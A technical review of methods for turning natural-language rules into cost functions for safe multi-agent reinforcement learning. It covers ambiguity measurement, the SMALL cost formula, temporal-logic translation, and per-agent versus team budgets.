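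| 4 | "respect" privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| 5 | "respect" freedom of thought, religion and so on | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| 42 | "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| 53 | "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

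With 12 readers, one dissenter gives an entropy of 0.41. Disagreement over Rule 42 therefore fell from the equivalent of one dissenter in every conversation to one dissenter in about 8 per cent of them.

But the 12 strategies were all prompts to a single model, and the result may well not hold for a panel of different models. Rule 3 caused the most disagreement between the five models but the least between the 12 strategies. Rules 2 and 5 were among the least disputed between models, with splits in 24 and 21 per cent of conversations, but among the most disputed between strategies. The experiment doesn't show whether rewriting helps with the rules on which models differ most.

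Seven people scored each revision 1 if it mostly preserved the rule's original meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. The selected revisions of Rules 42 and 53 both averaged 1.00, but the one for Rule 2 averaged only 0.43. A majority accepted just one of the five revisions from the prompting method. That method's version of Rule 53 required every reply to include an original song or rhyme that promotes good behaviour, presumably because the model had tailored the rule to one of its example conversations.

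### Agreement without the intended meaning

He and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency but does not guarantee that the new rule matches what the rule's author intended. The revision of Rule 2, for example, may have reduced disagreement largely by requiring less. A reply about a cake recipe neither opposes torture nor promotes it, so it arguably breaks the original duty to oppose torture but clearly satisfies the revised ban on promoting it.

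The paper contradicts itself about which version came first. Its discussion of the results calls the ban the original and the duty to oppose the revision, but the figure comparing the rules reverses that order. The full list of rules supports the figure. If the discussion were right, the revision would have made the rule stricter instead of weaker.

This difference in wording can change what agents have to do. Suppose a box falls in front of a fire exit in a warehouse. Robots that leave the box there comply with "robots must not block the fire exit" but violate "robots must keep the fire exit clear" until one of them moves it. A cost function based on the second rule would penalize them at every time step until then, while one based on the first would not penalize them.

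A rewrite can also remove all disagreement and still contradict every reading of the original rule. "No car may spend more than ten seconds outside the left lane" is easy to apply with a stopwatch. But a car that needs 20 seconds to pass a tightly packed convoy would break this rule, while all three readings of Rule 264 let it stay out because it has no safe gap to return to.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found a similar problem on a related task. He asked four models whether fixed code could check a given condition or whether applying it required judgement. For example, code can check "within three business days", but deciding whether a conflict of interest is "material" requires judgement. More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more about conditions taken from regulations, but accuracy fell from 88.8 per cent to 57.7 per cent. These accuracy figures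 should be read with some caution because a language model produced the reference answers for the real documents.

Rhodes also looked at cases where all four models labelled code as enough. The label was right 97 per cent of the time on regulations but only 83 per cent of the time on a set of rules for an AI agent, where the models tended to make the same mistake. So even unanimous labels need checking against cases with known answers. The person who gave the rule can provide these by judging a few dozen cases before anyone rewrites the rule. A revision that reverses that person's judgements is unacceptable, however low its entropy.

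### When several rules apply

Readers may agree about every rule on its own and still disagree about what to do when two conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot replies that people had already compared and used GPT-4o to judge which reply each of 21 principles favoured. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different replies, so choosing a reply also meant choosing between principles.

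In other pairs, at least one principle favoured one reply and none favoured the other. People still chose the unfavoured reply 28.9 per cent of the time in one dataset and 14 to 20 per cent in a second. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They took the 21 principles from a separate project and applied them to the datasets afterwards, and the apparent consensus depends on how GPT-4o interpreted them. Some choices may have been careless, but others may have followed reasonable standards not on the list.

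Their comparison of people with trained models is more useful for someone building a learned cost. They ranked the principles by how often each one won a conflict, then counted how many pairs of principles a person and a model ranked in opposite order. On the first dataset, two reward models, which learn from human choices to score replies, differed from people on 14 and 21 per cent of pairs. Language models trained to earn high scores from these reward models differed from people on 71 and 44 per cent, about as much as before training. The researchers asked the language models which reply they preferred but did not study the models' own replies, so the figures may not reflect their behaviour. Even so, a system trained on a learned score that matches human priorities may not share those priorities.

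Another approach is to look for situations where rules are likely to conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests, each setting two values against each other. They gave the requests to twelve models and measured how much the replies differed. They then checked five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. All five broke, or possibly broke, the Spec in 9.7 per cent of the cases where their replies differed most and 0.7 per cent of those where they differed least.

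Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement between models points to faults in the document. They reason that if five very different replies all fail, perhaps no reply would pass. This is plausible, though all five models could also have ignored a clear rule. The method can also miss a fault when the models behave alike. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

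The three models that judged compliance often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict 68 to 77 per cent of the time, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because it left out established science. As with Rule 2, the dispute was about whether an omission can break a rule.

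Later work has extended these methods:

- *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) searches the text of the Model Spec directly for contradictions, without testing any model's behaviour. It reports five that people confirmed by hand.
- *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) examines whether a judge gives the same verdict on a rule when it appears alone and when it appears among others. Its rewriting system sets one model to revise the rules while another searches for new cases that remain ambiguous.
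- *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a study in which different models applying the same constitution agreed only 73 per cent of the time. That study concluded that people can evaluate written principles only together with the model that will interpret them.

So if a team tests its rule with one model and then uses a smaller one to assign costs during training, it should repeat the test with the smaller model.

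### From chat replies to agents in an environment

Most of this research is about chat replies, so we can learn little about robots or cars from its percentages. The basic method needs a few changes but should still work, because any reader who can say whether a reply breaks a rule can also judge a described manoeuvre.

Readers judging a chat reply see all of it, but readers judging an agent's behaviour usually see a description that someone else has prepared. If the description leaves out the gap between two lorries, for example, readers may disagree because they imagine different gaps, or agree because they all imagine the same one. A simple check is to add the missing fact and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, the omission caused it. Code should also calculate anything measurable, such as whether the gap is two seconds long, so that an arithmetic mistake isn't mistaken for a dispute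 about meaning.

The choice of cases also matters more. Cars spend much of their time in the left lane, where nobody disputes the rule. If 95 per cent of randomly chosen moments are undisputed and the rest split five readers 3 to 2, average entropy is only 0.05 bits, even though readers may disagree about nearly every overtaking manoeuvre. He and colleagues formally aim to reduce worst-case disagreement, but their experiments reduce the average. For agents, it would be better to report the most disputed cases separately and include manoeuvres from several stages of training, since agents may reach new situations as they learn.

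Each manoeuvre should count once. A car that stays out for 17 seconds produces 17 time steps but only one disagreement about whether it should have moved back. If every step counts as a separate case, slow manoeuvres will dominate the average.

A yes-or-no vote doesn't show how heavily a breach should count compared with a collision, so someone has to ask the readers that separately.

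## Turning the rule into a cost

Once people have settled the wording of a rule, a program still has to work out what to charge each agent at every time step. This can be awkward even for short rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water", for an agent that walks around a grid. As a condition on the agent's path, the rule becomes

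Σ 1[on lava at step t] × 1[no visit to water before step t] = 0

Each bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore counts the steps the agent spends on lava before it reaches the water.

A programmer can write such a condition by hand, but researchers have also built systems that produce something similar from the sentence. Some output a map of forbidden squares or a similarity score, while others output code or a logical formula. The type of output limits which rules a system can represent.

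### Methods from 2021 to 2024

Yang and colleagues tested their agents mainly on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, some of which contained lava, water or grass. The agent collected objects for reward and could see only the 7 by 7 squares around it. Some rules limited how often it could enter a type of square, and others set a minimum distance from such squares. A third kind restricted order, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass".

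The agent's constraint interpreter took in the rule and the agent's current view and produced a mask and a threshold. The mask was a grid with a 1 on every square that had a cost under the rule and a 0 everywhere else. The threshold was the number of visits to those squares that the rule allowed. For example, one rule gave the agent special shoes for walking on lava up to five times, so the correct mask marked the lava squares and the correct threshold was 5. Predicting the threshold is useful because the user doesn't have to supply the budget separately, which SMALL, the method of Wang and colleagues, requires.

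Rules about order needed a different version of the interpreter, with an extra network that carried information from one step to the next. This version could begin to mark water after the agent had walked on grass. Choosing the right version required knowing in advance whether a rule depended on history.

The researchers applied several rules at once by adding the rules' masks together. This suits a list of prohibitions, but adding masks can only raise the cost. If "keep left" and "you may leave the left lane to overtake" are given as separate sentences, the second can't cancel the cost added by the first. A mask also marks places, so it isn't naturally suited to representing a rule about speed or direction.

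The interpreter learned from the correct mask and threshold for each rule, which the coded cost supplied as an agent moved at random. Later papers can give a different impression. Wang and colleagues, for instance, write that the interpreter learned to identify relevant objects "without explicit supervision", but Yang and colleagues list training without explicit labels as future work. Anyone comparing the methods should take into account that this one needs labels.

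Paid online workers wrote the sentences, 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for a robot simulator. Each worker saw a picture of the environment and was told which object the agent had to avoid, along with the relevant number, distance or earlier event. The researchers then removed invalid sentences. The workers were therefore describing cost functions that already existed, whereas somebody who gives agents a new rule writes the rule first. Even when a sentence was ambiguous, the interpreter had a single correct answer to learn.

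Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, did not use these labels. GPT-3.5 condensed the rule, and a smaller language model turned the result into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. A hand-written program produced a text description of the agent's situation, which the smaller model also embedded.

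The system then calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The cost was 1 if the similarity exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The method assumed that when an agent has done something forbidden, the description of its situation will probably resemble the rule. The threshold was 0.4 in a grid world and 0.55 in a robot simulator, so a value chosen for one environment won't necessarily work in another.

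In the grid world, this method caught 98 per cent of breaches, and about 90 per cent of its alarms were correct. But the rules there required the agent to avoid one kind of hazard, so a description that closely matched the rule usually indicated a breach. The method would have difficulty distinguishing "avoid the lava" from "stay on the lava", because a description of an agent standing on lava resembles both.

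Lou and colleagues credit GPT with eliminating ambiguity from the rules. Condensing the rules did reduce violations, in one layout from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode. However, if a sentence has two meanings and its summary has only one, GPT has chosen between them, and the method doesn't check that it chose the one the person intended.

The researchers also asked a language model directly whether the agent had broken the rule. GPT-3.5 did badly. GPT-4 caught far more breaches, but agents trained on its answers still did worse than those trained on the similarity score. Both models are now old, so this is weak evidence against asking a current one.

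Judging one moment at a time makes it hard to count visits or track their order. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each rule with the agent's whole path up to the current step. Under one rule, the agent starts with 20 health points, loses 3 for each step on grass and 2 for each step on lava, and must not die. After five steps on grass and two on lava, it has 1 point left, and another step on either will kill it. An agent on the same square with 17 points is in little danger, but a description of the square alone would be the same for both.

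The system used one network to embed the rule and another to embed the path. Training made the embeddings similar when the path broke the rule and dissimilar when it didn't. It also raised the similarity at the step where the breach occurred and lowered it at earlier steps. During use, the cost was 1 once the similarity reached a threshold.

Agents that incur a cost only when they break a rule learn slowly which earlier actions led to the breach. Dong and colleagues therefore spread smaller costs over the steps before a breach. Under a rule against touching lava more than eight times, their model also assigned costs to the permitted touches, the largest of these to the eighth. These costs are false alarms if the rule is read literally, but the researchers intended them. Someone who allowed eight touches because the route across the lava is useful may not want agents penalized for the first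 one.

The model labelled 98 per cent of pairs of rules and paths correctly. It detected 98 per cent of the breaches, and 81 per cent of the breaches it reported were real. Together, these figures imply that only about 8 per cent of the pairs were breaches, so a model that never reported a breach would still have labelled about 92 per cent correctly.

This method also relied on programmers to decide what the rules meant. A program used templates to generate descriptions of random paths, and the researchers wrote a separate check for each of more than 200 rules. One rule was "Do not cross lava more than five times". An agent that walks over a strip of lava three squares wide has crossed it once but stepped on it three times. A programmer has to choose which to count, and a model trained on the resulting labels learns that choice.

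### How SMALL calculates a cost

SMALL combines a similarity score like that of Lou and colleagues with a direct question to a language model. In the 2026 version, Wang and colleagues calculate the cost as follows:

1. A large language model condenses the rule into one sentence. Its prompt describes what the agents can observe and do, and includes a few examples of rules with good summaries.
2. An encoder based on BERT, a language model from 2018, turns the summary into an embedding.
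3. At every time step, a hand-written program called the descriptor puts each agent's observation into words, such as "Hazard Zones: 3m in North". The encoder embeds this text as well.
4. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, receives the rule and the agent's observation text and answers whether the agent is violating the rule. Its answer is the violation flag, v, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
5. The system multiplies the flag by the similarity of the two embeddings.

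The formula for each agent is

cost = v × max(0, similarity score)

Cosine similarity can be negative, so the max(0, …) turns any negative score into 0 to keep agents from earning a bonus for a breach. The paper calls the score "dist", although a higher value means the texts are more alike. Anyone who reimplements the method should be careful not to use a real distance instead.

The encoder learns from triplets of rules. Each triplet contains a starting rule, another with a similar meaning, and an unrelated one. For each triplet, the training loss is

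max(0, α + distance to the similar rule − distance to the unrelated rule)

where α is a margin that the designer chooses. Suppose α is 0.2, the similar rule is at a distance of 0.1 and the unrelated rule at 0.25. The loss is 0.05, so training moves the embeddings. Once the unrelated rule is at least 0.3 away, the loss is 0 and this triplet has no further effect. The researchers sampled 30 triplets and ran 95 rounds of tuning, using a separate set of rules from the one on which they later trained the agents.

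Here are some invented numbers to show how the cost formula behaves:

| Situation | Flag v | Similarity score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach described in words close to the rule | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Permitted behaviour on the same topic as the rule | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Breach described in words unlike the rule | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The middle row shows what the flag adds. When a car correctly moves out to pass a lorry, its description may mention lanes and overtaking and so closely resemble Rule 264. Similarity alone would give the car a cost of 0.90. In their 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues say they added the flag because similarity alone did not capture the rules well enough. They kept the similarity score because a language model may be able to recognise a breach but have difficulty putting a number on it.

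The last row shows a serious weakness. Suppose the rule is "Do not alarm the customers", and the descriptor reports "person 0.3 m ahead, own speed 2 m/s". Qwen may correctly flag a breach, but the two texts have almost no words in common, so the encoder may give them a low score, in which case the breach adds almost nothing to the cost.

The driving simulator illustrates how little a low predicted cost could deter a breach. Between 20 and 30 metres per second, a car earns an extra 0.08 reward per time step for each additional metre per second. If the Lagrange multiplier λ is 1, the extra reward offsets a cost of 0.05 once the breach lets the car go 0.63 metres per second faster, while a cost of 0.61 requires a gain of 7.6 metres per second. Training raises λ if the total predicted cost goes over budget, but breaches that cost 0.05 add little to that total.

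Wang and colleagues interpret the similarity score as a measure of how relevant the situation is to the rule, but training uses it as a measure of how bad the breach is. A robot that lightly brushes a hazard could therefore receive a larger penalty than one that hits a person, if the first description is closer to the wording of the rule. The person who gives each rule could instead choose a fixed weight for it to replace the score. Every breach that the flag catches would then count in full, but false alarms would too, whereas a low similarity score can currently reduce their penalty.

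Neither version helps when Qwen misses a breach, because v is then 0 and so the cost is too, however high the similarity.

### Where SMALL can lose part of a rule

The cost formula comes last in the process, and parts of the rule's meaning can be lost before then. The losses described here are possibilities that follow from the design, and Wang and colleagues do not report them. Tests on specific rules would be needed to find out how often they happen.

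The summary prompt tells the language model to "remove extraneous modifiers". In "keep left unless overtaking", "unless overtaking" is a modifier. If the model removes it as extraneous, the summary becomes "keep left", and a car that overtakes correctly breaks the rule. A good model would probably keep such a prominent exception. It may be more likely to drop a phrase such as "even briefly" from "Do not block the fire exit, even briefly", because the phrase looks like emphasis, although it rules out a lenient reading.

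The prompt also includes instructions to standardise synonyms and fit the summary to templates for the environment. Standardising is harmless when two words mean the same thing, but the model might also merge "touch" and "approach" in a rule about hazards, even though a robot can approach a shelf without touching it. If the templates contain no entry for the hard shoulder, a summary that fits them can't include a duty to make room for people standing there.

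An example in the paper shows how the summary can settle what a rule refers to. The original instruction tells agents to reach their targets without collision and "avoid those circles", and the summary replaces "those circles" with "the Blue Hazard Zone". This is presumably right if the only circles in the environment are blue hazards. In a warehouse with blue and yellow circles on the floor, the model would have to guess which ones the person meant, and the summary wouldn't show that this was a guess.

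The person who gave the rule can easily check this step by reading the one-sentence summary before training starts. Giving the flag model, Qwen, the original rule would also be sensible, because it could then apply an exception that is missing from the summary. The paper describes the model's input only as the "natural language constraint", which could mean the original or the summary.

The triplets train the encoder to tell topics apart, but not to tell permission from prohibition. "Do not enter the loading bay" and "Stay inside the loading bay" are opposite instructions about the same place. A triplet pushes the starting rule away from an unrelated rule, such as one about speed, so the tuning is unlikely to separate these two in the embedding. Wang and colleagues expect rules that mention similar objects to end up close together.

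The flag should prevent the worst result, because Qwen processes the rule's wording and can classify a robot outside the bay as complying with the ban on entering it. But the agents also receive the rule's embedding, which lets the same policies follow different rules in different episodes. If opposite rules have almost the same embedding, the agents get nearly identical inputs but are penalised for opposite behaviour, so they may learn a compromise that suits neither rule. A designer could reduce this risk by adding triplets in which the third rule covers the same topic as the first but requires the opposite.

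The tuning also never compares a rule with a description of an agent's surroundings, because every triplet consists of three rules. The cost depends on that comparison. Tuning may correctly place "Do not alarm the customers" close to "Avoid frightening shoppers" but still leave it far from any description in metres and seconds. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by training directly on pairs of rules and paths.

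Learned costs for chat replies can also penalise a reply for its topic instead of its meaning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that an earlier cost model heavily penalised replies containing certain terms, whatever the context. In one example, that model gave a safe reply a harm score of 0.80, while a model fine-tuned on labelled examples gave it 0.05. The second model and the choice of example are both the paper's own, so the comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

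Qwen judges each agent from a description of the present moment, so it can't apply a rule that depends on history unless the descriptor supplies that history. For "keep left unless overtaking", a programmer could add a line such as "Car 2 has been outside the left lane for 40 seconds", but someone would first have to notice that the rule depends on time and then write code to track how long each car has been outside the lane. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptor is hand-made and could fail if the format of the observations changed.

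If the rule is ambiguous, the flag may also switch between readings, because nothing in the design makes Qwen interpret "overtaking" the same way at every step. A car in the gap between two lorries could incur a cost at one moment and none at the next, even though its situation hasn't meaningfully changed. The cost that agents receive would then not match any single reading of the rule.

### Code and temporal logic

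The flag requires one question per agent per time step. With five cars and 50 steps, that is 250 questions per episode, and training may take many thousands of episodes. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) estimates that a GPT-4 call takes 1 to 10 seconds and costs 1 to 10 US cents, so the questions for one episode would cost $2.50 to $25. A small model such as Qwen is much cheaper but may misjudge more cases.

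Another option is to use a large model once, to write the cost function as code. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives a language model descriptions of the constraint and the observation, then asks for a Python function that returns 0 for a safe observation and 1 for an unsafe one. Running the function at every step then takes very little computation. The code also applies the same interpretation of the rule every time, and a person can inspect it before training.

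In that paper, the model is prompted to be "a little more conservative" and allowed to count near-breaches as unsafe. This deliberately shifts the boundary, so the function misses fewer breaches but penalises more acceptable behaviour. That may suit a robot near a cliff. Under "keep left unless overtaking", however, it could penalise a car for moving out slightly early to pass a lorry, which the drivers behind might prefer.

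A function that runs without errors may still be wrong. *The End of Reward Engineering* warns that language models can write reward functions that look plausible but are incorrect or unsafe, and suggests restricting them to safe templates. Running the function on cases the person has already judged is a more direct check. It catches many coding mistakes and also reveals a reading of the rule that the person would reject. Like the flag, a function can use only the facts in its input, including any history.

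**Rules as formulas.** Temporal logic is a more compact language for rules about time. It builds formulas from basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the car is in the left lane". The operator G means "at every step", F means "at some step", and U means "until". One way to write the motorway rule is

G(not left → overtaking)

The formula means that whenever the car is outside the left lane, it is overtaking. It keeps the exception and its scope but doesn't define overtaking, so another program has to decide at each step whether "overtaking" is true. The dispute over the car between two lorries is about what counts as overtaking, so the formula is the same under the one-at-a-time reading and the whole-line reading.

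Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, show how a formula can influence training. They take a formula someone has already written and convert it into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur. The rule about lava and water needs only three states. The automaton starts in "waiting" and moves to "satisfied" if the agent reaches water first or to "broken" if the agent steps on lava first. Its state stores all the history the rule needs, so a designer who adds it to the environment's state can calculate the cost without any other memory.

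Their system is for a single agent that learns from recorded paths. It adds a penalty, calculated from the automaton, for generating paths that are likely to violate the formula:

total loss = α × logic loss + (1 − α) × ordinary training loss

Here α sets the formula's weight. The logic loss can cover rules that can be judged only on a complete path, such as "eventually reach the goal while always avoiding hazards", because an agent that hasn't reached the goal yet may still do so. Ansarifard and colleagues therefore require an explicit end marker and count any path without one as failing the formula. A cost that had to classify the rule as satisfied or violated at every step would handle such a rule badly.

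Writing rules as formulas also exposes ambiguities that are easy to miss in English. "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" could be written as "(not lava) U water", where U means "until". Under the standard definition of "until", the agent must eventually visit the water, so an agent that avoids both would violate the formula. Yang and colleagues' condition allows that agent because it counts only steps on lava. Most people would probably read the rule the same way, but someone who wanted the agent to fetch water before doing anything else might not.

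**Comparing several translations.** When a language model translates a rule only once, it may choose one reading without showing that others are possible. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) therefore has a model translate each requirement five times independently. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then checks whether the translations are equivalent. If they aren't, the system marks the requirement as sensitive to ambiguity and produces examples that help people clarify it.

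Those examples may be the most useful part for someone preparing a rule. If one translation of the lava rule requires a visit to the water and another doesn't, the solver can find a path that only one of them allows, such as a path that avoids both the lava and the water. The person can then decide whether that path follows the rule they meant, without reading a formula.

It matters how a system decides that two translations are the same. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) had six language models translate each of 15 requirements five times, and people checked all 450 resulting formulas by hand. The researchers measured consistency by comparing each model's five formulas for a requirement in pairs. If four match and one differs, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so the score is 0.6.

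Formulas counted as the same only if they matched exactly, apart from parentheses and the names of the basic statements. This test would count "at every step, not on lava" and "it is false that the agent is on lava at some step" as different, although a solver would show that they are equivalent. Inconsistency also needs careful interpretation because a model may produce five different formulas for a clear rule if the rule is complicated enough. The list of requirements labels some as ambiguous and others simply as hard to reason about.

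Different code can also lead to the same behaviour. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model translated a requirement to stay near the centre of a lane into barrier functions, which a controller uses to measure how far a car is from leaving the safe region. The functions took various forms, but the cars' paths overlapped completely. It is therefore better to compare what two translations do in particular situations than to compare their text.

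As with paraphrases, agreement between translations doesn't show that a rule is clear. Five translations of Rule 264 might all be "G(not left → overtaking)". A solver would find them equivalent, although "overtaking" still has at least two meanings. The prompt should ask the model to define every important word using quantities that the simulator can measure, such as speeds and gaps, so that the translations can differ in what they count as overtaking.

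*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) generates the alternatives more systematically. Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic to measured quantities and time limits, so it can express rules such as "stay two metres away for the next ten seconds". The method keeps several grammatical analyses of a sentence and turns each into a formula. It then merges duplicates and gives each remaining formula a plausibility score.

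This method suits sentences such as "After unloading, wait at the ramp and return within 30 seconds". The 30 seconds could cover only the return or both the waiting and the return, and could start when the robot finishes unloading or when it leaves the ramp. The person can choose from a list of candidate formulas. But the method targets ambiguity in grammar, and might not detect that a single word like "overtaking" has two meanings. A high plausibility score also doesn't show that the person meant that reading.

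### Choosing a method for a rule

All of these methods start with a sentence. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) instead proposes inferring the constraint from demonstrations of good and bad behaviour, such as picking up a key or drinking poison in a text game. This may help when people recognise a breach easily but can't describe it well. But somebody has to supply the bad examples, and these need interpreting too.

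The right method depends on the rule, and one set of agents may need several methods. Code or logic works better when people can define the rule's important terms as measurable quantities, because they can inspect the result and it stays the same throughout training. A language model's flag is more useful for rules that depend on judgement, if the description contains the relevant facts. The table gives a starting point for common kinds of rule.

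| Kind of rule | Example | Suitable methods | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden object or place | "Avoid the blue circles" | Code or a mask; SMALL if the wording varies a lot | How close an agent has to be before it pays |
| Limit on visits | "Walk on lava no more than five times" | Mask and threshold, or code with a counter | What counts as one visit |
| Order of events | "Do not visit the lava before the water" | Temporal logic, or a model that judges whole paths | Whether the agent has to visit the water at all |
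| Exception | "Keep left unless overtaking" | Code or temporal logic with "overtaking" defined; SMALL only with history in the description | Whether the exception survives the summary, and when it ends |
| Ambiguous grammar | "Robots must not follow people with trolleys" | Several candidate formulas, with the person choosing between them | Single words that have more than one meaning |
| Judgement or purpose | "Do not alarm the customers" | Violation flag with a fixed weight | Whether the description includes what would alarm a customer |
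| Easy to show but hard to state | "Move around people politely" | Learning from good and bad demonstrations | Which details the model has picked up from the examples |

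## Applying one rule to several agents

Most methods described so far evaluate one agent at a time. Applying a rule to a team also requires deciding which agent to penalize for a breach, whether a limit applies to each agent or to the whole team, and whether the agents can observe enough to comply. SMALL, the method of Wang and colleagues, has these choices built in. It predicts each agent's cost from a description of what that agent observes, sums these costs over all agents and time steps, and compares the total with a single budget.

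SMALL's formal definition of a cost is broad enough that it could represent a rule about the group. The problems come from how SMALL calculates the cost in practice.

### One budget for the team or one for each agent

Suppose two warehouse robots work under the rule "No robot may cross the wet floor more than five times", and each crossing costs 1. The designer gives the team a budget of 10, five for each robot. Robot A crosses ten times and robot B never does. The total cost is 10, which is within budget, although robot A has crossed twice as often as the rule allows. The cost function counted every crossing correctly, but the budget limits the team's total rather than each robot's crossings.

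Training won't correct this, because the Lagrange multiplier λ rises only when the total exceeds 10. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, note that limiting each agent separately would require one multiplier per agent. Robot A's multiplier would then rise for as long as robot A averaged more than five crossings, while robot B's stayed at zero. Gu and colleagues' formulation has separate limits for each agent, as does *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025). *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) extends the theory behind such limits to costs that the whole team shares.

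Shmueli and Shperberg set one limit for the team and apply it to the average of the agents' costs. Robots A and B have an average cost of 5, so they would meet a limit of 5. Anyone who saw that 5 in a settings file could easily mistake it for a limit on each robot.

Totals and averages also behave differently as a team grows. With 20 robots, a total limit of 10 crossings allows an average of half a crossing each, while an average limit of 5 allows 100 crossings in all. The rule's purpose can help determine which limit to use. If the aim is to protect each robot's wheels, the limit should apply to each robot, but if it is to keep the floor clean, the total should stay at 10 however many robots there are.

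Separate limits still apply only on average. If the two robots alternate days, with one making all ten crossings each day, each averages five a day, but one of them breaks the rule every day. A better solution is to build the allowance into the cost and set the budget to zero. Each robot's first five crossings each day then add nothing to its cost, and each one after that adds 1, so Robot A's cost would be 5. Because costs can't be negative, the team's total is zero only if every robot complies, so a single team budget is enough.

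However, a budget of zero is hard to meet. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams to fight simulated battles under limits on casualties. Given the same amount of experience, none of the methods they compared met a limit of zero, and their own method met only 5 of the 12 looser limits. With a learned cost, false alarms could also keep the total above zero even when no robot has broken the rule.

When agents share a resource, the team's total use is often the right quantity to measure. *s³* (2026) trains teams of language-model agents and penalizes them according to the fraction of their joint allowance of tokens (the units of text a model processes) that they use. Four agents with 1,000 tokens each receive the same penalty for using 2,000 tokens in total, whether two agents used them all or all four used equal shares. The penalty applies only when the team solves its problem, because penalizing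 failed attempts would reward a failing team for giving up early. This exemption makes sense for token use, but under a safety rule it would let a team that failed its task break the rule without penalty.

### Breaches that no single agent can see

"No more than two robots in the corridor" is a joint constraint, since no robot can break it alone. Suppose three robots are in a winding corridor and none can see the others. SMALL queries its language model about each robot separately, and each description mentions only one robot in a corridor. The model returns "no" each time, which is correct given that description. The total cost is therefore 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, although the robots are breaking the rule.

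The cost also depends on the robots' view of each other. If the model answers correctly from each description and every flag costs 1, the same three robots could incur any of these costs:

| What each robot can see | Robots flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No other robots | None | 0 |
| Only the robots next to it in the line | The middle one | 1 |
| Both other robots | All three | 3 |

Improving the language model or adjusting the individual costs can't fix the case in the top row, because each robot there has the same description as a robot that is alone in the corridor. If that description has a cost of 0, the three robots have a total cost of 0. If it has a cost of 0.5, their total is 1.5, but a lone robot that complies with the rule also gets a cost of 0.5.

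The 2024 preprint on SMALL contains a simpler example. All 83 rules for its grid world tell the robots to avoid colliding with each other and to stay off some kind of terrain. But the descriptions listed in the preprint mention only the tile a robot is on and any hazard or reward ball next to it, so a language model can't tell from them whether two robots are on the same square. The 2026 version says the descriptions may include neighbouring agents, so Wang and colleagues may have fixed this. In the preprint's robot simulator, the reported cost counts only contact with hazards, so it doesn't measure how well the robots avoided each other.

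A designer can deal with the corridor by calculating the cost from the joint state, meaning the positions of all the robots at once. The simulator has this information during training even if the robots don't. If n robots are in the corridor, the cost could be

max(0, n − 2)

The team's cost would be 1 with three robots and 3 with five. Someone who thinks five robots are no worse than three could use a fixed cost of 1 instead. If a group rule requires judgement, a program could describe the whole team and ask the language model one question about it. In the driving simulator, this would take 50 questions per episode instead of 250, although each description would be longer.

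Even with a correct cost, the robots may lack the information they need to comply. A robot at the corridor's entrance that can't tell how many others are inside can't predict whether it will be penalized for entering, so it may learn to stay out altogether. The team might also learn to let only the same two robots use the corridor, which satisfies the rule but leaves the corridor unused when those two are busy elsewhere.

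Communication helps, but in Shmueli and Shperberg's system, agents can learn only what their teammates did at the previous step, not what they are about to do. If one robot is inside the corridor and another is waiting at each end, both waiting robots may see that there is room for one more and enter together, exceeding the limit. The designer could make robots announce their intention one step before entering, with a fixed order of priority in case two announce at once.

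### Who should pay for a collision

In the preprint, when two agents collide, the coded cost assigns 1 to the agents involved. This is reasonable for "do not collide", which applies equally to both. But "yield to vehicles merging from the right", which Wang and colleagues give as an example of a traffic rule, puts the duty on one driver. If a car on the main road fails to yield and hits a merging car, only the main-road car has broken the rule.

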